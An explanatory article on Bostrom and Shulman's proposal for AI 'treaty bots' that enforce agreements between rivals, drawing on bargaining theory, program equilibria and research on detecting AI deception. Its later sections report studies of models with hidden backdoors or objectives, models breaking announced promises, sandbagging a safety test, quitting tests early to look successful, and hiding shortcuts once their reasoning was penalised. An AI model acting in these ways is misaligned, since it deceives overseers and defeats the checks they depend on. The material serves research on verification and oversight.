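# AI-Enabled Credible Commitments and Verifiable Treaties: Bostrom and Shulman's Proposal

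## Why rivals cannot trust promises, and what Bostrom and Shulman proposed

AI-enabled credible commitments are agreements that two parties can rely on because an AI system, whose workings both parties can examine, judges or enforces the terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested the idea in a list of propositions about digital minds that they circulated in 2022. They mainly had in mind agreements between rival states, though much of the reasoning also applies to companies and to factions within one country.

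A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible, detectable or harmful to whoever breaks it. Within a country, courts and police enforce contracts, so a builder and a client who dislike each other can still sign one. No court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Treaties therefore rely on verification (checking whether a party is keeping the agreement) and on whatever the other side can do about a breach.

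### The commitment problem

Scholars had long cited anarchy, the absence of a world government to police states, as a cause of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that anarchy does not explain why governments fight instead of settling. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could divide the disputed land or money accordingly and avoid the destruction.

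In Fearon's model, state A wins a war against state B with probability *p*, and the war costs A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than fighting, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With a prize of 100, even odds and costs of 10 on each side, war is worth 40 to each, and both would prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting. The result assumes that neither government is risk-seeking and that the two can divide the prize. Fearon considers indivisible prizes, such as a throne, a separate possible cause of war, but doubts that they matter much, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues.

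Now suppose that the two sides will divide the prize next year, and that A is growing stronger. Today each would win a war with probability 0.5, but next year A's chance will be 0.9. If B fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40. If B waits, A could get 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80, by fighting, so A will accept no less than 80. That leaves B at most 20, so B attacks now. B may well get less than 20 by waiting, because in Fearon's own model the stronger side makes the demands and leaves the weaker side only what it could have got by fighting, which for B next year would be nothing.

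This is a waste for both of them, since war today leaves A with 40 as well. A would promise B a 50–50 split next year to avoid it. But next year A could take 50 by keeping its promise or 80 by breaking it, and B can work this out in advance. This is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. B will hold off only if A can bind itself now to leave B at least 40.

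Small shifts in power need not lead to war. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.6, A could insist on no more than 50, leaving enough to satisfy B. In this example, war becomes unavoidable once A's future chance passes 0.7, because the change in A's chance multiplied by the prize then exceeds the combined cost of fighting.

Fearon's general version runs over an endless series of periods. In each one A demands a share, and B accepts it or goes to war, with the winner taking everything from then on. A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ in the first period to *p*₂ in all later ones, and both sides multiply the value of each further period by a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1. A can try to buy B off by handing over the whole prize in the first period. Even that fails when

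*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)².

Roughly, B attacks when its expected decline is large compared with its costs of war. The more the two governments care about the future (the closer *δ* is to 1), the smaller the decline needed to make B attack, because a single war then does little harm compared with an endless run of bad settlements.

B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. A need not be greedy, or B paranoid, for this to happen. Both sides know all the numbers and understand each other's motives perfectly.

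Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. The Russian government might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a preventive attack. But a stronger Russia could have pressed harder, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise would have been worth little. Fearon does not claim that this logic alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, and he thinks fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk war.

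Commitment can also fail when states gain a large military advantage by striking first. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings give people a reason to keep many ordinary promises, but they do not help here because the victim of the first betrayal has no chance to retaliate. Territory that is itself a source of strength creates another commitment problem. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. This led to a war that Fearon judges both sides clearly wished to avoid.

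### Private information

Fearon's other main cause of war is private information about strength and resolve, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. A government knows things its rivals don't about its own forces and how much it is willing to suffer. If both sides in the example felt certain of victory, each would value war at 90, and no division of 100 could satisfy them both.

Rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same estimate, but talking may not give them the same facts, because even a weak government gains by sounding strong. Fearon analyses a simple case in which A makes a single demand without knowing how costly B would find a war, and B can first make a statement at no cost. Unless A chooses its demand at random, it demands the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. Powell (2006) describes the resulting dilemma as a trade-off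 between risk and return, since a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Its leaders knew much better than the Russians did how far a decade of reform and training had improved the Japanese army, and most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's leaders if they said their forces were good, and explaining how they planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

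Better evidence could in principle solve a problem of this kind. It would not help B in the earlier example, where nothing is hidden. B needs a change in what A will want to do, or be able to do, next year. Fearon mentions one traditional method, in which a rising state gives away or limits some sources of its new strength. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

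Fearon deliberately limits his account to rational governments that act as single units. He accepts that irrational leaders, and leaders who leave others to suffer the consequences of war, also start wars. More believable promises would probably do less to prevent those wars.

### The text and its status

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* is a long bulleted list that Bostrom and Shulman first drafted in 2020 and revised in 2023 (version 1.21). Most of it concerns matters other than agreements, such as which AI systems might be conscious and what people would owe them. The remarks on agreements are mainly under two headings, one on security and one on social organisation, and many are a single sentence long.

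Bostrom and Shulman put the propositions forward "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to "officially" endorse them. According to an online comment, apparently by one of the two because it is written as "we", the list is what was left of a book they abandoned when the project bogged down and other priorities came up, and they decided to publish a working outline. According to the 2023 revision, the paper was to be published in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* in 2025, but in August 2026 Bostrom still listed it on his website as forthcoming.

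This history helps explain why the text contains no model or worked case. Bostrom and Shulman also do not cite Fearon, though they write that AI could provide "the means to credible commitment", and much of what they suggest fits his two categories well. Readers have to supply much of the argument connecting one bullet point to the next.

### The core claim

The argument for trusting an AI's promise over a human's has three steps.

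Developers can shape what an AI system pursues, but nobody can design a head of state to care more about a treaty than about re-election. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineering and inspecting motives will eventually give a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) "highly aligned agents". They extend the prediction to humans altered by biotechnology, which is much more speculative.

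People can also inspect those motives. A foreign minister's rivals have to guess at her sincerity from what she says and does, but an AI system is a set of files, and its developers can record every step of its computation. Reading intentions from that record is much harder. This step of the argument therefore depends on a forecast about interpretability, the research that reads what an AI system represents or intends from its internal workings.

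Finally, people can copy an AI exactly. Bostrom and Shulman specify AIs with "non-indexical" goals, meaning goals that do not refer to whoever holds them. Two copies of an AI that wants *itself* to be rich will compete with each other, whereas two copies that want a certain border left alone will work toward the same goal. Because such copies share their motives, the parties could test many of them to predict how the one in charge of the treaty will behave. Copying also deals with succession, since an exact copy starts with the original's commitments, whereas a new government may repudiate what the last one signed. However, tests can miss a fault that appears only in a situation nobody tried, and every copy will have that fault. One party might even plant such a fault on purpose. This is a backdoor, a hidden disposition or flaw that changes an AI system's behaviour when a secret signal appears.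 Bostrom and Shulman use the term "Trojan horses" in the same sense.

Together, the steps suggest that rivals could check a promise built into an AI in a way that they cannot check a human promise. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "treaty bot" for an AI built to judge and enforce an agreement.

In the earlier example, B needs more than the ability to inspect such a system. Suppose that A and B build an AI that sincerely intends to give B 50 next year, and that both have inspected it thoroughly. If A can switch it off once A has grown strong, B can still expect an offer of 20 at best. B already knew A's motives, so the AI helps only if it controls something that A cannot easily take back, such as the prize itself or enough of A's forces to make a breach damaging to A. Inspection then gives B grounds to believe that the AI will use this control as agreed. The proposal therefore asks A to give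 up real power in advance. A has some reason to do so, since the alternative is a war today that leaves A with 40.

Inspection addresses the problem of private information more directly, and could solve more of it on its own. Bostrom and Shulman describe an AI inspector that would have full access to private computers or sites, report only whether a rule was broken, and then discard what it saw. They have in mind crime inside privately owned computers, but a similar device might also have helped the Japanese government in 1904, which needed to prove that its army was strong without revealing its plans.

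Bostrom and Shulman are more confident about enforcing agreements than about reaching them. They write that treaty bots would widen the range of possible deals but might not end the contest over which deal to choose. They also recognize that the technology could enforce bad agreements as well as good ones. Their examples of what exact copies of a committed mind could enforce include minority rights, the renunciation of war, and "tyrannical rule". An arrangement strong enough to make a rising power keep its promises could produce lock-in, where an institution or set of values becomes so firmly fixed that later people cannot change it.

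Shulman returned to the subject in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argued that strong evidence of danger from AI itself, such as the discovery that a model was planning a takeover, would make it easier for rival governments to slow down together, because each could see that the other had the same reason to hold back. In 2024 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that AI could be more transparent than people, and so easier for parties to verify to one another. But he said the hard cases come early, when the side that is behind cannot assess the leader's system for itself and the leader may not want to hand it over.

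## Treaty bots: AI systems that judge and enforce an agreement

To see what a treaty bot would do, suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will own more than 10,000 automated weapons, meaning machines that can choose and attack a target without a person's approval. State A has better AI researchers than State B.

### Drafting the treaty

The negotiators struggle with the definition. A delivery drone becomes a weapon when someone attaches a bomb to it, and a remotely piloted drone may become an automated one after a software update. If the treaty covers only machines built as weapons, A can stockpile delivery drones and convert them later, but if it covers everything that could become a weapon, B has to count its crop sprayers. A remotely piloted drone looks the same as an automated one, so the negotiators can't avoid these problems by counting something visible, as they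 could with missile silos.

With a treaty bot, A and B could write down the rule they actually want, for example that neither may prepare to field more than 10,000 automated weapons at short notice. Whether a warehouse full of delivery drones breaks this rule depends on how quickly the owner could convert them and whether its explanation for having them is plausible. Bostrom and Shulman expect treaty bots to enable some deals that depend on subjective judgement and would be hard to reach through legal contracts. They also suggest that neutral AI systems could settle factual disputes where no clear, objective standard defines a breach.

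Human arbitrators can make subjective judgements too, but A and B cannot test an arbitrator on thousands of invented cases before appointing her. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, notes that nobody can ask the writers of an old text what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system could discuss a wide range of borderline cases with the negotiators before they sign, then be stored and apply what it learned long afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that for a weapons ban, it might be enough for the system to stop all flagrant violations while rarely interfering with normal activity, even if it decided some cases differently than the negotiators would have.

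Bostrom and Shulman write that many treaty bots would need at least human-level general AI. They do not explain why, but the drone treaty suggests a reason. The bot would have to understand engineering, military planning and excuses, and A could employ clever people and AI systems to find arrangements that the bot would misjudge. A simpler program could count serial numbers, but this would not help much with the delivery drones.

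### Building a bot that both sides trust

A and B could build the bot together and make it transparent and understandable to both. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if either side cannot detect subtle backdoors or vulnerabilities the other could introduce. For example, A's engineers might train the bot to ignore any factory whose paperwork contains a certain phrase, and B's engineers might never find out.

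Alternatively, B could design the bot and A could inspect and accept it. The side better at finding hidden functions would then do the inspecting. This procedure fails if B cannot design a sufficiently capable bot.

A state that cannot find a backdoor in a human-level AI may well be unable to build such an AI either. The second procedure therefore helps mainly when B is only somewhat behind, and a state that is far behind may have no good option. Bostrom and Shulman do not discuss the danger that A, while inspecting B's design, might find an honest mistake, such as a type of camouflage that the bot cannot recognise, and accept the design without mentioning it. B could insist on a right to make repairs later, but A would then have to inspect every repair.

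Bostrom and Shulman expect organisations to find it easier to build enforcement bots for internal use than to build them jointly with a rival. A government may be able to trust everyone who worked on its own bot, but this is much harder when half of them work for the rival.

### Inspection without leaks

Once the treaty is in force, B suspects that A keeps software for converting delivery drones on its military servers. A will not admit human inspectors, who would see its other secrets. The AI inspector is meant to solve this problem by forgetting everything but its verdict. Bostrom and Shulman add that its source code could be public so that all parties could verify how it works. They cite earlier work by Shulman (2010) and Robin Hanson (2016).

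A report of "breach" or "no breach" is too short to contain a blueprint, which should reassure A. B can read the public code to learn how the inspector should behave, but B also needs to know that A is running that code and has not shown the inspector a fake server. The inspector also cannot search a computer that A has hidden.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. An inspector that can access every file on a server still learns little from an encrypted file without the key. A and B could treat any refusal to unlock a file as a breach, but each would then have to trust the inspector with the keys to its most sensitive messages.

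### Mutual inspection in game theory

B can learn from inspection whether A is cheating, but it is less obvious why inspection should stop A from wanting to cheat. A result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma gives one answer. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each state gets 2 if both keep to the cap and 0 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that state gets 3 and the other gets −1. If A and B choose once and at the same time, both exceed the cap.

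In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It works even if the players meet only once and can't punish cheating in a later round.

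A cannot replace its program after B's program has read it, so both states in the drone treaty would likewise have to give up real control of their weapons. Tennenholtz also proved more generally that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. Those outcomes include lopsided treaties as well as fair ones, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

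*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also calls the copy-matching program "extremely fragile". Two versions that differ even slightly defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python. A and B could avoid this by running exact copies of a jointly built bot, but their own military systems would hardly be identical.

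One way round the problem is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Martin Löb's theorem in logic implies that two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though their conditions seem circular. But Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

Another program cooperates without running the other program with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise runs it and copies its choice. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain stops after about 20 runs on average. A program that always defects against it would get 3 in 5 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.15, far less than the 2 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*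 that this program and the proof-based one also cooperate with each other, so A and B would not have to agree on a method. With three or more states, simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers.

These results assume that each program can read the other in full. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and players do not randomise between programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give testing as an example, since a program can pass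 every test and still behave differently on an untested input. A backdoor works this way, so a treaty bot that A and B have only tested could leave them no better off than having no bot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. In one set of runs, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The exact figures mean little outside these toy programs. But if real inspections work similarly, A and B could spend a lot on improving them and see no benefit until the inspections cross some threshold.

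The study was partly about the danger that AI systems meant to check each other could use the same transparency to collude. A and B would have to consider this if they relied on two bots to watch each other.

### Tests with language models

Researchers have begun to replace hand-written programs with language models. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using the models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, which would avoid the need for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such code. They gave the models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed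 comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names. Newer models would probably do better, but a treaty bot is much harder to read than a short Python program.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program before each revision. Copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which types of program would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but purely self-interested programs took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins. The programs mostly stopped analysing each other's code after the first round and relied on past behaviour instead, so the cooperation may come more from ordinary tit-for-tat than from being able to read each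 other's code.

Without inspection, a model's promise may be unreliable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models make a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. Where deception was most common, over 90 percent of the broken announcements were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so A's model and B's model might disagree about whether they had made a promise.

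### Judging a disputed case

Five years later, A has 9,000 automated weapons and has parked 40,000 delivery drones next to an air base. A's government says the drones are for disaster relief, and B's government calls them a breach. By now the bot has spent years watching both states and listening to their arguments, and its goals may have shifted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to deal with such drift in *AGI and Lock-in*. The simplest is to start a fresh copy of the original system and teach it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Since the choice of facts could influence the verdict, they would start several copies, give each a different summary, and let the copies discuss what the others should be told. If the verdict depends on the order in which a copy receives the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

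A majority vote can remove errors that are effectively random. If each copy had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, a majority of eleven copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. However, eleven copies with the same backdoor would all give the same wrong verdict if it were triggered.

A and B cannot constantly reset the systems that monitor them, because those systems need to remember what they have seen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have less experienced copies of the systems supervise and retest them. If the copies still could not agree, a cautious institution could choose an imperfect but safe answer. In this case, the bot might order A to move the drones away from the base without declaring a breach.

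The three think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storing information, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the intended goals. They mainly have in mind an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which could protect its computers and take its time. A treaty bot between two armed rivals might have neither advantage. Frequent resets also raise an ethical problem, because they would be a serious wrong if done to human minds, and some AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

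### Enforcing the verdict

If the bot finds that A has broken the treaty, it needs some way to act. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In the drone treaty, the bot might hold codes that both states' automated weapons need to fire, or it might command its own force. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, giving up AI-run forces would be close to disarmament. He hopes for disarmament but thinks any such ban would need a system that could stop attempts to break it.

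Whoever controlled that system could use it to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers who will cooperate, and automated forces could remove that need. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want autonomous military and security forces only under the joint supervision and control of multiple stakeholders in society, with active measures to prevent coups. In the same interview, Shulman proposed that different factions jointly audit the motives of these AI systems and approve them by a large supermajority. The systems should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because otherwise a plotter could change their goals. They would also need principles for cases where a president, a legislature and a supreme court disagree about what is legal.

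Even a faithful bot could fail if other AI systems found ways around the treaty. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI, raises this problem for agreements that people make before advanced AI exists. He imagines two companies that agree to share their future AI profits and adopt common safety measures. One of them later builds an AI to maximise the value of its shares. That AI secretly creates another, which earns money elsewhere and sends it directly to the shareholders, so the other company has little chance of recovering its portion. The AI might also corrupt the courts. If the other company foresees this, it will probably not sign. In the drone treaty, an AI loyal to A might arrange for a private firm abroad to build the extra drones, perhaps without anyone in A's government asking it to.

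O'Keefe's remedy is law-following AI. Both parties would promise that every sufficiently advanced AI they train or use will obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on itself. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the systems and how their developers trained them. Neither party could use AI to gain a legal advantage unless the other had equal access to it, and any ambiguity would be resolved in favour of tighter limits on the AI. O'Keefe expects this to give the parties much more assurance, but not complete assurance.

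Law-following AI seems a good answer for two companies in a country with working courts. It is weaker for states, because A can change its own laws. If A's parliament repeals the treaty, an AI that obeys A's law no longer has to follow the cap. A could instead build its systems to obey the treaty whatever parliament decides, but each of them would then be much like a treaty bot, and B would have to check them all for backdoors and find any that A had not declared. Law-following AI could stop an honest government's own systems from cheating on its behalf, but inspectors would still have to catch a government that means to cheat.

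### Agreements that last too long

The same technology could protect arrangements that ought to fail. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many governments have fallen because soldiers or other essential supporters joined a coup or declined to stop one. A ruler whose forces were all loyal AI systems would not face that danger. Bostrom and Shulman think despots could become harder to overthrow and have less need to consider the interests of the public or the wider elite. They add that peace between countries might become harder to keep if governments could reliably stop their people from revolting against a war.

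Companies could use treaty bots to fix prices. Cartel members are often tempted to undercut one another, which protects customers, but a bot could punish any that did so. Bostrom and Shulman worry that stronger cartels could also block the wider cooperation that society needs to regulate them.

A and B might also choose the wrong terms. Suppose a third state, which never signed, builds 100,000 automated weapons. A cap of 10,000 now leaves both A and B exposed, and a bot that enforces it makes matters worse by stopping them from building more. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from an approved source, such as a democratic vote.

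The obvious rule for the drone treaty is that the bot accepts amendments only when both states agree. If A could amend the cap alone, B would have no protection. But if both must agree, B could refuse to correct a mistake that favours it. An expiry date would limit the damage from bad terms, but it could also bring back the commitment problem if A is growing stronger, and tempt B to attack before the treaty ends.

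## Detecting lies and hidden loyalties in AI systems and people

Suppose A and B have signed their drone treaty, and A's engineers helped build the treaty bot. When the bot reports that A's warehouses are clean, B wants to know whether the bot really concluded this, and whether it would change sides if someone in A's government sent it a secret signal. B also wants to know whether A's defence minister is lying when she says that the drones beside the air base are for disaster relief.

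Detecting lies and detecting hidden loyalties require different evidence. A bot with a backdoor may report honestly for years before it receives the signal that triggers the backdoor, so a lie detector might find nothing wrong. A government minister is harder to examine than a bot, since nobody can copy her or record her thoughts.

### Reading internal states

Shulman puts much of his hope in what he calls neural lie detectors, tools that look inside an AI system for signs that it believes something other than what it says. He told Patel that an AI carrying out an elaborate plot would probably have to know about the plot, at least some of the time, and know how to recognize when to act. That knowledge would be somewhere in the network, where researchers could find it. He cited early work by Collin Burns, who found patterns inside a network that tracked whether statements were true, without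 first labelling them as true or false.

Many such detectors are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99 percent of deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

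Other lies are harder to catch. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four open models for *Liars' Bench* (2025). The three detection methods they tested systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not have spotted from the conversation alone, which are the ones B would most want help detecting.

Lies are hard to detect partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one. A model that says something false may be mistaken or playing a part. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a February 2026 workshop where about 25 researchers discussed how to judge lie detectors. They agreed almost unanimously that anyone proposing a detector should explain how they know the model is lying and what would have to change for the method to stop working. They also wanted evidence that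 a detector works on material unlike its training data.

The researchers thought it important to learn what happens when someone trains a model against the detector, but too early to expect every study to test this. B cannot leave the question for later, because A can practise against the detector if A can get hold of it.

As part of the research, Shulman suggests training AIs to lie in front of a detector, for example by claiming that the sky is green, and seeing whether they eventually get away with it. If they do, governments at least learn not to rely on that detector. He also likes tasks with a result that anyone can see. For example, researchers could give an AI the keyboard of an isolated computer and reward it for breaking the security and making a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know the safeguards failed, even if they don't understand how.

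Shulman's other main method is adversarial testing, in which researchers construct situations where lying or betrayal looks rewarding. A liar has to keep inventing details that fit together, while an honest witness only has to remember what happened, and Shulman thinks an AI would find it hard never to slip. He accepts that an ideal AI that could always tell when it would get caught could be honest only in those cases. To make that strategy harder, he suggests finding how the AI represents the evidence that a situation is real, triggering that representation artificially, and watching what the AI does.

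### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person can read this much more easily than a network's internal activity. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment on a model that sometimes quit a set of tests early so that it seemed to have passed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

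However, the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In an Anthropic experiment from the same year, researchers slipped hints into questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Developers might be tempted to penalise a model for writing down bad intentions. Google accidentally did something similar in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without doing it properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and the details come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

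During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that Google also examined, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

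Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving. B should therefore examine how A's engineers trained the bot as well as what it writes, and refuse a bot whose training punished it for incriminating thoughts. B would need reliable training records to enforce this.

B may also not know which tests to ask for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model. And some reasoning may never appear in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

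### Comparing independent models

B can sometimes avoid the problem by asking an AI of its own. Shulman imagines left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each training a model to predict events accurately, then using interpretability to extract what the model actually believes. He expects these models to give the same answers, whoever builds them. He compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs although their religions' creation stories conflict. Someone who cannot follow the technical work can still see that the answers agree.

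For the drone treaty, A and B could each ask their own model how long it would take to arm 40,000 delivery drones. If both answers are three days, A's government will find it hard to insist on three months. Bostrom and Shulman note that partisans who believe they are right have reason to support such a method before anyone knows its conclusions, so A and B would do well to agree on it before a dispute arises.

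Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same flawed data, or if one is a modified copy of the other. It also helps only with questions that both models have the evidence to answer. If only A knows what software is on its servers, B's model can't reliably answer questions about it. And B can't infer from the models' agreement about drones whether A's model has a backdoor.

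### Hidden loyalties

In the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the software grading its answers would favour, and to keep quiet about this (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. Between them they examined the model's internal workings, searched its training data and probed its behaviour. The fourth team failed, but it could only send the model questions and read the answers.

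This is encouraging for auditors with full access, though three successes with one model are weak evidence. The objective also affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations, which left plenty of clues, whereas a backdoor that waits for one signal might leave almost none. The teams knew they were looking for something, and nobody was trying to thwart them, as A's engineers might.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each faction needs people it trusts among those who create, train or audit the models. American conservatives, for example, might believe an unwelcome answer from Elon Musk's Grok that they would dismiss from a company they considered hostile. Bostrom and Shulman describe similar chains of trust, in which each person trusts an authority that can check an AI, and the AIs checked by different authorities all agree. B's public could accept a treaty bot on the word of B's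 own engineers, but those engineers still have to be good enough to find what A's engineers may have hidden.

At present they probably would not be. Shulman compares the task to checking Windows for backdoors that would help the CIA. Russian or Chinese experts could search the program and reject it if they found one, but they could not be sure of finding every flaw. With AI, both the neural network and the ordinary software around it may have hidden dispositions.

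Even if nobody can reliably find backdoors, it may be possible to make them harmless. Shulman suggests further training that would stop a hidden disposition from controlling the AI's behaviour, or a majority vote among several systems, which would need to have different origins. He thinks governments should pay for this research whether or not they want treaties. Otherwise an army that buys AI from a contractor could find that a code word makes its weapons work for the contractor.

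### When the leader keeps its model

Shulman's hardest case comes early in the development of advanced AI. Once the technology is mature, he expects each state to be able to train its own trustworthy adviser using textbook methods. But suppose that before then, state A is well ahead and offers state B a deal on safety standards and a share of the proceeds from AI. B cannot judge A's system without examining it closely, but A does not want to hand over the software and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). B needs the deal partly because it lacks them, so A would lose much of its bargaining leverage once B had a copy.

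Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that it would help if both sides could inspect all the data and feedback that went into a model. Each could then retrain the model from scratch and check that the weights matched, much as programmers can compile a program from its source code and compare the results. Wiblin recognised that A would often refuse. Shulman replied that Wiblin was too optimistic even about what would happen if A agreed, because people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software that anyone could read.

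Repeating the training shows that A supplied the real recipe, but not that the recipe is harmless, because a backdoor that came from the original data will reappear in B's copy. Shulman thinks even a record of every change to the code and every team meeting might not be enough. But he would still want the records, since a conspirator who has to produce a full history has more chances to make a mistake.

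He also suggests that B could learn something without receiving the model by having its own weaker AI cross-examine A's stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker AI might be able to verify a proof or experiment that it could not have devised. A's model would have to follow strict rules, such as stating its predictions before an experiment, letting cameras film the work and giving consistent answers to follow-up questions.

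Researchers could test the rules by rewarding a strong model when it follows them and still deceives a weaker judge. Shulman pointed to an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its answers to programming problems. The researchers tested ways to get correct programs without accepting any backdoors. They made some progress but did not stop every backdoor.

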